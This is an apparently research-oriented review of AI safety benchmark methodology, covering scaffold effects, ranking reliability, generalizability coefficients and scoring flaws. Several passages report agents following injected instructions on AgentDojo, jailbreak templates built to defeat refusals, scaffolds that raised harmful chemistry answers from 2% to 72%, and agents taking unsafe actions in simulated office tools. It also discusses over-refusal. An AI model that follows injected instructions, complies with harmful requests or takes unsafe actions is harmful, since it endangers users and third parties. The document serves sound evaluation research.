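In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 items twice, once by choosing from options and once in their own words. Without options, the measured safety rate was 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 points higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy. On MMLU, which served as a test of knowledge, the score was 9.2 points lower without options. An LLM judge scored the open-ended answers and code scored the multiple-choice answers, so these gaps combine the effects of format and grader.

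The models' ranking on sycophancy also depends on the measurement. The table gives the percentage of non-sycophantic answers on the 500 items of the main study and on the 70 items of the format experiment.

| Model | Direct, 500 items | Map-reduce, 500 items | With options, 70 items | Open-ended, 70 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
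| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 29.3 |

In the format experiment, GPT-5.2 led Opus by 15 points with options and trailed by 15 without them. Gringras presents this as a case of format changing the order of models. The evidence for the reversal is fairly weak, because each 15-point gap is slightly less than two standard errors with 70 items, and this pair is the most extreme of ten possible pairs. Opus also led GPT-5.2 on the 500 items of the main study, which had options too, so the choice of items probably contributed to the reversal.

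The size of the format effect varies between models. Removing the options raised Opus's score by 32.9 points but GPT-5.2's by only 2.9. Some differences between models also persist under every method. Llama ranks last in all four columns, although by only 0.6 points in map-reduce.

On BBQ, the models' scores spanned 6.7 points when questions came with answer options but only 2.5 points when they were open-ended, because almost every open-ended answer counted as safe.

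### Rules for reading an answer

An earlier version of the study classified refusals by searching for keywords. Gringras later replaced the keyword search with an LLM judge, as preregistered, and checked five exploratory findings under both methods. Only the finding that map-reduce reduces needless refusals was unchanged. With the judge, a drop of 14.2 points for DeepSeek on borderline requests became a rise of 3.6, and the share of worker calls that seemed to leak harmful information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. One measure of agreement no longer collapsed, and a distinction between three types of safety behaviour held only for clear-cut requests.

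Keyword rules are especially risky when comparing scaffolds. Scaffolds tend to produce longer text, and a keyword rule can mistake long reasoning about a harmful request for partial compliance. The rule's errors then differ between conditions and look like effects of the scaffold. The LLM judge is more trustworthy, but nobody has checked its scores against those of blinded human raters. A second judge, Opus 4.6, agreed with it on 94.7% of the responses that both scored.

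Even without an LLM judge, a model-by-grader interaction can arise from errors in extracting the letter from a multiple-choice answer. In a side test of commercial agent software, the extraction code read the pronoun "I" as option I. Because one product wrote long answers and another usually gave a single letter, this bug widened the gap between their scores from 15 points to 48. In the main code, taking the last option a model named, instead of the first, raised Llama's BBQ accuracy in one condition from 76.7% to 93.0% and barely changed the other models' results.

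The measured score also depends on how unreadable answers are counted. The main analysis counts them as unsafe, on the view that they would be failures in deployment. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Opus loses 14.7 points in map-reduce when they are counted this way and 10.7 when they are excluded.

### What the shares of variance mean

Gringras also divided the variation in the 60,112 yes/no results by source.

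| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model by benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold by benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model by scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Residual | 77.6% |

The benchmark accounts for 33 times as much variation in scores as the scaffold, mostly because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how they define a safe answer. This main effect cancels out when all the models are tested on the same benchmarks, so its size doesn't show whether their ranking is reliable. The model-by-benchmark interaction can change the ranking, and it accounts for more variation than the model does.

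Scaffolds account for only 0.5% of the variance, despite a loss of 7.3 points in map-reduce, because individual yes/no results vary far more than the average rates do. The average rates in the four conditions have a variance of about 9 squared percentage points, which is slightly less than 0.5% of the variance of a single yes/no result at these rates (about 1,940). The small share also averages over very different cases. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek's score differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst conditions.

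The 77.6% residual combines differences between items, each model's strengths on particular items, the three-way interaction and chance, because each model answered each item only once per condition.

The formula for G requires variance components, but these figures are shares of the sums of squares. Using them anyway, with four benchmarks and four scaffolds, would give an error of 1.9/4 + 0.5/4, or 0.6, plus a negligible residual, and an incorrect G of 1.5/2.1, or about 0.71.

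Suppose the models had no general tendency to be safe or unsafe, only strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks. Some models would still come out ahead by luck in an average over four benchmarks, and that lead would count toward the model share in the table. With an interaction share of 1.9%, this alone would produce a model share of about 0.7%. Up to half of the 1.5% in the table could therefore be interaction, which has to be subtracted to estimate the model share properly.

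### One index for four benchmarks

Gringras estimated the variance components, treating both the scaffolds and the benchmarks as samples from wider classes. The method needs a complete table, so Gringras excluded Gemini, which was missing a sycophancy score. That left 80 average rates, one for each combination of five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks. G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, and the estimate changes a great deal depending on the data and method.

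| Analysis | G | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, five models | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.88 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 |
| Before excluding any responses | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 |
| All six models, REML | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 |

With so few models, more responses from each would hardly narrow these intervals. Opus gave safe answers 80.5% of the time across all conditions, while the other four models in the main analysis ranged from 66.8% to 70.5%, so Opus accounts for about three quarters of the variation between the five averages. To calculate the interval, Gringras repeatedly drew five models at random, allowing repeats. About a third of such draws leave out Opus, and the other four models differ little.

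The published G and model variance imply a minimum detectable difference of about 13 points between two models' composite scores. A smaller gap could come from the sampled benchmarks and scaffolds alone. Of the ten pairs of models, only Opus and DeepSeek differ by that much, at 13.7 points, and the threshold is uncertain because there are so few models.

Gringras made stronger claims in earlier versions of the study. On the project page for one of them, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), Gringras gives G as 0.000, says that the rankings "reverse completely across benchmarks" and concludes that composite indices are unreliable. The variance shares were also different in that version, whose dashboard lists 8.1% for the model, 19.3% for the benchmark and 0.4% for the scaffold. They probably changed because of the new scoring and the exclusions. If a correction to the data can cut the model's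 share from 8.1% to 1.5%, readers have reason to be cautious about both figures.

The October version concludes more carefully that these data can't support using a single composite index to decide whether to release a model. This follows from the interval, because a release decision shouldn't be based on a number whose reliability could be zero. Adding benchmarks would help most, because the model-by-benchmark interaction is the largest component. But even with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds, the predicted G is only 0.51.

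This result doesn't show that safety scores are unreliable in general. The interval reaches 0.88, so five models are too few to tell whether reliability is low. This G also applies to an average of four unlike tests, treated as a sample of all the tests and scaffolds someone might have used. A company that wants to compare two models on one benchmark, in one scaffold, is asking a much narrower question. For sycophancy with direct calls, the gap between Opus and Llama was 38 points, and with 500 items its standard error is at most about 3 points. The difference is clear for direct calls, although it nearly disappears in map-reduce.

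### Scaffolds that do more

The study provides less evidence about agents than its title might suggest. Multiple-choice questions account for 80.7% of the scored responses, and the benchmarks measure proxies such as bias and truthfulness, not harmful actions. The scaffolds are simple, and the models called a tool in only 24% of the ReAct responses. The models date from February 2026. Opus 4.6 also helped build the test software, which could favour it in ways that are hard to detect. Without Opus, the loss in map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. But leaving Opus out doesn't resolve the concern about bias for G, because the estimate of G depends so much on that one model.

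Nobody seems to have replicated the study yet. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an earlier version of it as evidence that scaffolds have little effect on measured safety when the format stays the same. That fairly summarizes the pooled averages, but BBQ scores still fell 7.6 points under the multi-agent scaffold, which kept the answer options.

Starace's own preregistered experiment measured the ability of five models in three scaffolds on the two easier levels of GAIA. For Claude Opus 4.7 on level 2, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart if attempts spoiled by a software fault are excluded, and 14 points apart if they are counted as failures. For GPT-5.5 the gap was about 6 points. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to scaffolds, but the data contradicted this. Differences in tools may explain part of the gap, since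 the ReAct scaffold had a different set from the other two.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, with and without existing scaffolds for scientific work. It counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer. The table shows how many percentage points each scaffold added to the attack success rate for requests without a jailbreak, so higher figures are worse.

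| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

The DrugAgent scaffold raised GPT-5.2's rate from 2% to 72% but had no effect on GPT-6-Luna. The questions had no answer options to begin with, so a switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions can't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues don't yet know which part of the scaffold is responsible.

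A rough calculation from the table suggests that a change of scaffold typically moved a model by about 12 points relative to the others. That is twice the size of the interaction that lowered G to 0.38 in the earlier worked example. But most of it comes from one scaffold, DrugAgent. Without DrugAgent the figure is about 6 points, and some of that is chance, because each request is worth 2 points. GPT-5.5 filled all three judging roles, so a bias in that model would affect every cell in the table.

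Unlike these tests, *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an agent takes a harmful action. It gave agents 44 office tasks in simulated email, chat, calendar and document services, and compared the databases before and after each run to see what the agent had done. The grading uses no answer options or LLM judge. Agents given full instructions for the services took unsafe actions at rates of 7% to 33%, depending on the model and scaffold. In OpenClaw, the only scaffold used with all six models, the five most successful models were within 10 points of each other on task success, but their rates of unsafe actions ranged from 7% to 23%.

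Only 24 of the tasks test safety, so the standard error of the gap between 7% and 23% on new tasks could be as large as 11 points, even though each task ran five times. The design also provides little evidence about how models and scaffolds interact. Codex ran only GPT-5.4, and Gemini CLI ran only one Google model. Only OpenClaw and Claude Code share more than one model. They share three, which leaves two degrees of freedom for estimating the interaction.

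## Do agent-safety benchmarks rank models in the same order?

In 2026, two teams each tested a set of models on several agent-safety benchmarks and found little agreement in how the benchmarks ranked them. The benchmarks may measure different behaviours, which would not be a fault in any of them, or the scores may be too noisy to produce consistent rankings. Some of the disagreement also comes from scoring rules that reward the wrong thing.

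### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared twelve models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. They ran 50 AgentHarm requests, 50 InjecAgent cases and 50 cases in each of five AgentDojo workspaces, such as banking and travel. For ODCV-Bench, they used published scores covering 78 to 80 runs per model. The table gives the percentage of unsafe results for seven of the models.

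| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | none | 92 | 42 | 16 |

The team measured agreement with Kendall's W. To calculate it, an analyst ranks the n models on each of the m benchmarks and adds up each model's ranks. S is the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean, and

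W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Kendall's W is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models in the same order and 0 if every model ends up with the same total of ranks. With four benchmarks, random orders give an average W of 0.25. Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 with a p-value of 0.94, so random orders would produce at least this much agreement 94% of the time. The calculation covers 11 models, because rate limits kept Llama 4 Maverick from finishing AgentHarm.

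Li and colleagues call the rankings essentially unrelated and consider this consistent with four independent dimensions of safety. But failing to find agreement doesn't show independence, because the test could easily miss weak agreement. With 11 models and four benchmarks, W has to exceed about 0.46 to be significant, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.28.

Sampling noise also lowers agreement. With 50 items and a rate of 20%, the standard error is 5.7 points. Ten of the 11 models scored between 4% and 20% on AgentHarm, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Binomial error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, so up to 60% of the variance among those ten could be noise. The true share is probably lower, because all the models received the same requests and any shared difficulty cancels when they are compared. InjecAgent hardly ranks the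 models because ten of the 11 scored zero, even though the team had chosen the stronger version of its attacks to avoid this.

But noise can't explain the largest reversals. AgentDojo tested each model on 250 cases, so the standard errors are at most about 3 points, and the gap between Grok's 40% and the 100% of three other models is too large to be chance. Noise also pulls correlations toward zero, but the correlation between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench was −0.53. That correlation was not significant after correcting for the six pairs of benchmarks.

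The AgentDojo column needs checking before anyone relies on it. W. Li and colleagues calculate the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's security score, which is right only if a high security score means the attack failed. By their figures, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the injected instructions every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks measure prompt injection. Grok was the safest of the 11 models on AgentDojo but the least safe on the other three benchmarks.

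Li and colleagues attribute the 100% rates to highly capable agents following all instructions, including injected ones. They also point out that the models rank in nearly the same order in four of the five workspaces, but a reversed scale would produce an equally consistent order.

The result depends heavily on the direction of the AgentDojo column. W is about 0.19 instead of 0.10 when calculated from the published rates with the standard correction for ties. If the column were reversed, W would be about 0.56, with a p-value near 0.01, so the same data would show significant agreement. The reversal is only a possibility.

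### Eighteen models on three benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using each benchmark's official code and scorer, with one run per benchmark. Eighteen models have scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Only five have scores on AgentDojo, too few for a useful comparison.

The table shows five of the 18 models. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. R-Judge specificity is the share of harmless records that the model labels harmless.

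| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Nova-Lite | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, the worst R-Judge specificity and the second-worst InjecAgent score. The team compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The correlation was +0.30 between R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent, +0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

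The apparent trade-off between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm disappeared when the sample grew from seven models to 18. With the first seven, the correlation was −0.64, which suggested that models that did less harm on request were also worse at recognizing harmless behaviour. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

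The estimate from 18 models is also imprecise. It ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.45 to +0.48, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. Li and colleagues' W is based on only 11 models, so chance could affect it even more.

### A good score for always answering "unsafe"

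R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it catches. Of the 571 records in the release that Wang and colleagues used, 301 are unsafe, or 52.7%. A program that always answers "unsafe" without reading anything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527. Its score is

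F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with usable output scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. F1 does not directly count harmless records that a model labels correctly, so o3-mini scored only 0.702 despite recognizing 97% of them. Llama-3.1-8B recognized 4%, and its other published figures also imply an F1 of about 0.70.

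Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and on unsafe records, clearly separates o3-mini (0.76) from Llama-3.1-8B (0.52). The program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.5. Specificity has the opposite weakness to F1, because a program that always answers "safe" would get a perfect score.

How closely R-Judge scores track general knowledge also depends on the metric. Across 20 models, their correlation with scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, was +0.76 for F1, +0.71 for balanced accuracy and +0.16 for specificity. Two analysts who applied different metrics to the same R-Judge answers could therefore disagree about whether more knowledgeable models score higher.

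### When failure looks like safety

An agent may cause no harm because it refuses the task or because it isn't capable enough to finish it. Many scores don't distinguish between these two cases.

For InjecAgent, Wang and colleagues report the share of attacks that a model resisted among its valid outputs (those the scorer could use). Depending on the model, 38.7% to 100% of the 300 cases produced valid outputs. The team therefore also calculated each score with all invalid outputs counted as successful attacks, and again with all of them counted as safe.

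| Model | Valid outputs | Safe, valid outputs only | Safe, invalid = attack | Safe, invalid = safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.3% | 76.9% | 61.0% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.3% | 35.1% | 24.3% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.7% | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |

The two Llama models are about equally safe on their valid outputs, but those outputs come from different sets of cases, which may differ in difficulty. The larger model is 12 points safer if invalid outputs count as attacks, but almost 19 points less safe if they count as safe. Models with more general knowledge tended to produce more valid outputs (ρ = +0.55), so the invalid outputs are not a random sample.

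The appropriate figure depends on the use. If an unreadable output stops the agent, a company that runs the agent exactly as tested can reasonably count that output as safe, but a developer who plans to fix the formatting can't, because the agent might then carry out the attacker's instruction.

Wang and colleagues define safety on AgentHarm as one minus the average share of the harmful task that the agent completed. An agent that accepts a fraud task but calls the wrong tools can therefore score as well as one that refuses. Poor tool use may partly explain why Llama-3.1-8B ranks first. When a second LLM judge counted refusals instead, the refusal rates correlated at 0.69 with the safety scores. The two measures rank models similarly, but a model's rank can depend on which measure a benchmark reports.

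The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly tested agents on 12 everyday tasks, such as processing refunds, and tried not to count a failure to do the task as safe behavior. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes how the testers gave each task its own safety criteria. One criterion might be that an email doesn't reveal a colleague's health information. If the agent never sends the email, the testers mark the criterion as not applicable and leave it out of the safety percentage.

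Leaving out criteria that don't apply creates the same problem as scoring only valid outputs in InjecAgent, because an agent that often fails early gets a percentage based on only a few criteria. Baek and colleagues therefore also track how often criteria don't apply. Most benchmarks provide even less information. Li and colleagues count 24 of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks as measuring only safety, not useful work.

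Differences in capability can make benchmarks rank models differently even if the models are equally willing to cause harm. A weak model may rank higher on AgentHarm, where failed attempts count as safe, and lower on R-Judge, where it has to understand a record of an agent's actions. Its AgentHarm rank could also fall after an update that improves its tool use but doesn't change its refusals.

### Do tests of the same behaviour agree?

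If benchmarks disagree because they measure different behaviours, two tests of the same behaviour should agree. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a jailbreak test, both of which measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. In the jailbreak test, chat models received 50 forbidden requests inside three templates designed to defeat refusals.

The team used MMLU and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, to remove the part of each ranking that general knowledge could predict. The remaining correlation with the jailbreak test was +0.72 for AgentHarm (across 19 models), −0.11 for R-Judge specificity and +0.21 for InjecAgent.

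The correlation of +0.72 has a 95% interval of +0.17 to +0.97 when the team resamples whole developers. The estimate leaves out two models without a usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 or higher for safety, the correlation would be +0.46 and its interval would include zero. OpenAI models graded both tests, so a shared bias could add to the agreement, although the jailbreak scores hardly changed with a Gemini judge. Even so, an AgentHarm ranking that was mostly noise would be unlikely to correlate this strongly with another test.

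Comparing model rankings on InjecAgent and AgentDojo would be an even better test, because both measure prompt injection in agents, but neither team has enough data to do it. Wang and colleagues have AgentDojo scores for only five models, and almost all of Li and colleagues' models scored zero on InjecAgent.

### Three factors behind eight chat benchmarks

Chat models are cheaper to test than agents, so much more data is available on them. For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, none of which tests agents. Two of the four authors work at AISI.

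Item response theory estimates the properties of the items and the models together, as Keller and colleagues' model does. In the version that the team used, the probability that a model gives a safe answer to an item is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ describes the model and b is the item's difficulty. A model whose θ equals b gives a safe answer half the time. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. If θ is one unit above b, the probability of a safe answer is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3. Unlike a plain average, θ puts models on the same scale even if they answered different items.

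Item response theory is also useful when most models score close to 100%. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on Anthropic Red Team, a set of adversarial prompts. The estimates of θ for those 67 models still spanned almost five units. The method gives more weight to the items that separate models best, but it can't add information that the answers don't contain.

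Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete data, they then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying tendencies, or factors, that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 |
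| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01) |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | The two benchmarks correlate at 0.58 |

OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, were between −0.67 and −0.77, too strong to be noise. The benchmarks rank models in nearly opposite orders because a model that refuses more of everything scores better on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but worse on OR-Bench-Hard. Averaging the eight benchmarks would hide this disagreement and count refusal several times, since several of them measure it.

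The third factor is less certain. Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching strings of text, so their correlation may come partly from the grading method. Do-Not-Answer was designed to test refusal but groups with TruthfulQA. Rivera and colleagues warn that the factor names summarize statistical patterns and are not necessarily validated concepts.

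Even a single benchmark can mix behaviours. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items. Some items are direct harmful requests, some put the request in a longer context, and others ask for copyrighted text. The team hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. A statistical model with separate tendencies for the three kinds of request predicted the hidden results better than the best one with a single underlying tendency (log-loss of 0.258 against 0.322, where lower is better).

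Two systems with the same HarmBench score may therefore differ in how they handle copyright and direct requests for harm. This result calls into question Rivera and colleagues' assumption of a single θ for HarmBench, although they used only 296 of its items. Stewart and colleagues also found that three related datasets barely distinguished the models, because average pass rates were already between 92% and 94%.

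### Separating noise from real differences

Noise weakens the correlation between two benchmarks by an amount that analysts can estimate. The standard formula is

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of benchmark 1 × reliability of benchmark 2)

Reliability here is each benchmark's generalizability coefficient, G. If two benchmarks have a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, their observed correlation would be about 0.8 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or 0.45. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation.

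Wang and colleagues published the reliabilities that this correction needs. They repeatedly split each benchmark's items into random halves, correlated the models' scores on the two halves, and adjusted the result for the benchmark's full length. The reliabilities were 0.99 for R-Judge specificity, 0.98 for InjecAgent and 0.96 for AgentHarm. The correction changes the correlation between InjecAgent and AgentHarm from −0.33 to −0.34 and leaves the other two correlations the same to two decimal places. It is approximate because these are rank correlations, but noise from the choice of items clearly isn't why the benchmarks disagree about these models.

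The correction doesn't cover errors that shift both halves of one model's results together. These errors count as lasting differences between models, as does an interaction with a single scaffold. Causes include a judge that favours one model, a rule that counts failed attempts as safe, and a provider that routes one model's requests differently on the day of the test. Repeated runs on different days would reveal only the routing error.

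Noise is a more serious possibility in Li and colleagues' comparison. If binomial error accounts for 60% of the variance among the ten closely spaced models on AgentHarm, its reliability for ranking them is only about 0.4. AgentHarm was far more reliable in Wang and colleagues' data, partly because their models' safety scores ranged more widely, from 0.24 to 0.89. Because G depends on the models tested, a value from one panel can't be used to correct the correlations in another. Li and colleagues' own item-level results would allow a better estimate of the reliability for their models.

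For the chat benchmarks and for Wang and colleagues' 18 models, the evidence suggests that the scores count different things. This fits the model-by-benchmark interaction that Gringras measured in the scaffold study. It is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the behaviours tested and how much from the scoring rules. To find out, testers would need at least two benchmarks for each behaviour, with different kinds of graders, and would have to run them all more than once on the same models.

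Benchmarks could rank models differently because they test different behaviours, because their scores are noisy, or because they use different grading methods. Each cause would leave a different pattern in such data. If the behaviours differ, tests of the same behaviour should correlate strongly and tests of different behaviours weakly, even after the correction. If noise is the cause, a benchmark should correlate poorly with its own rerun as well as with other benchmarks, and the correction should raise all the correlations. If grading is the cause, benchmarks should agree mainly when they share a type of grader.

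Such a study would need more models than either team used. It would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.3. Correcting for unreliability doesn't reduce the number of models needed, because it scales up the confidence interval along with the estimate.

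## Would more tasks make the ranking reliable?

Adding tasks is the usual way to make a ranking more precise. Hardy and colleagues calculated that on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, more tasks would do this for a ranking of systems but would do little for a ranking of the models inside them. The leaderboard, which is public and run from Princeton, covers nine benchmarks and runs many of its models in more than one scaffold.

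These benchmarks test whether an agent can complete web searches, programming problems, scientific analyses or airline bookings, so the scores measure ability, not safety. The 29,923 runs cover 1,117 tasks. A "model" in these data is a language model at one reasoning setting, so GPT-5 with high effort and GPT-5 with minimal effort count as two of the 54 models.

### Two reliabilities from the same runs

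For each benchmark, the team estimated the variance components with a Bayesian logistic model and then calculated G for two objects of measurement. The formula for ranking models is the one given earlier, in which the model-by-scaffold interaction σ²(ma) is error. The formula for ranking systems moves that interaction into the signal, together with the scaffold's general effect σ²(a):

G(system) = S / (S + (σ²(mi) + σ²(ia) + σ²(residual))/n_i), where S = σ²(m) + σ²(a) + σ²(ma)

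All the remaining error is divided by the number of tasks, so enough tasks can bring G(system) as close to 1 as anyone likes.

| Benchmark (tasks) | Scaffolds | Models | Model–scaffold pairs tested | G, models | G, models, unlimited tasks | G, systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (45) | 3 | 34 | 56 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode (65) | 3 | 17 | 37 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
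| ScienceAgentBench (102) | 2 | 19 | 25 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| τ-bench Airline (50) | 3 | 23 | 42 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (50) | 2 | 24 | 26 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO (307) | 2 | 13 | 14 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA (165) | 2 | 21 | 34 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench (33) | 2 | 18 | 30 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online-Mind2Web (300) | 2 | 13 | 23 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

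On GAIA, the same runs give a G of 0.318 for ranking models and 0.990 for ranking systems. Models account for 4.2% of the variance in single outcomes, scaffolds for 19.4%, and the interaction between them for 7.9%. For ranking models, the signal is 4.2 and the error is 7.9 plus about 0.2 from tasks and chance, so G is 4.2/12.3, or 0.34. For ranking systems, the signal is 4.2 + 19.4 + 7.9 = 31.5 and the error is only about 0.25, so G is 0.99. The published figures differ slightly because they are medians of a distribution of estimates. Most of the system signal comes from the scaffolds' general effect, so G is high partly because one GAIA scaffold is better than the other for most models.

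The published components reproduce the published model reliabilities only when the number of scaffolds, n_a, is set to 1. The reliabilities therefore seem to describe a leaderboard that tests each model in a single scaffold, although every benchmark in the data had two or three. Averaging each model over two scaffolds on GAIA would raise G from 0.34 to about 0.51.

Adding unlimited tasks helps far less. The largest gain is 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, and the gain is below 0.01 on four of the nine benchmarks. According to the ceiling formula, reaching a G of 0.8 with unlimited tasks would take two scaffolds on τ-bench Airline, nine on GAIA and 23 on Online-Mind2Web.

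### Do two scaffolds give the same order?

Hardy and colleagues also define **inter-scaffold reliability**, by analogy with the agreement between two human raters. It is the correlation to expect between the models' scores in two randomly chosen scaffolds on the same tasks:

ρ = (σ²(m) + σ²(mi)/n_i) / (σ²(m) + σ²(mi)/n_i + σ²(ma) + σ²(residual)/n_i)

A model's strength on particular tasks, σ²(mi), counts as signal here because both scaffolds use the same tasks. As the number of tasks grows, the terms divided by n_i approach zero and the formula approaches the ceiling on G for a single scaffold, which is why the two measures have nearly the same range.

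The estimates run from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard. These intervals don't overlap, so the order of models is very probably more consistent across scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard than on Online-Mind2Web. The intervals are too wide to support many conclusions about the benchmarks in between.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small comparison of three models in four scaffolds on the retail part of τ-bench. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another, came between them in a third and finished last in the fourth. Some of these changes in rank could be due to chance, since Sonnet led Haiku by one task in three of the scaffolds.

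The paper also cites a finding that τ-bench's official few-shot scaffold, which shows the agent worked examples, loads examples that overlap with the airline test tasks. Hardy and colleagues list a few-shot scaffold among their three for τ-bench Airline. If it is the official one, part of the scaffold effect may come from leaked answers, and if some models use those answers better than others, the difference would appear as an interaction between model and scaffold.

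A scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its overall score. In the pooled data, Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that task-specific effects vary more between scaffolds than between models. Failures with one scaffold may therefore be a poor guide to failures with another, even if the overall scores match.

### Where more tasks do help

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, with at least five attempts at each. A LessWrong post, *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, compared neighbouring systems on the leaderboard and found that 24 of 25 adjacent pairs were too close to tell apart. The systems ranked 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%. Agents were fairly consistent across attempts (intraclass correlations of 0.5 to 0.8), so the uncertainty came mainly from the small number of tasks.

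At a success rate of 65%, those correlations imply a standard error of about 4 to 4.6 points for one system's rate, nearly as large as the gap between ranks 5 and 13. Halving that error would take about 356 tasks. A G of 0.99 for systems is compatible with this error because G reflects the spread of the whole field, so a test can separate the best systems from the worst almost perfectly and still fail to separate systems ranked next to each other.

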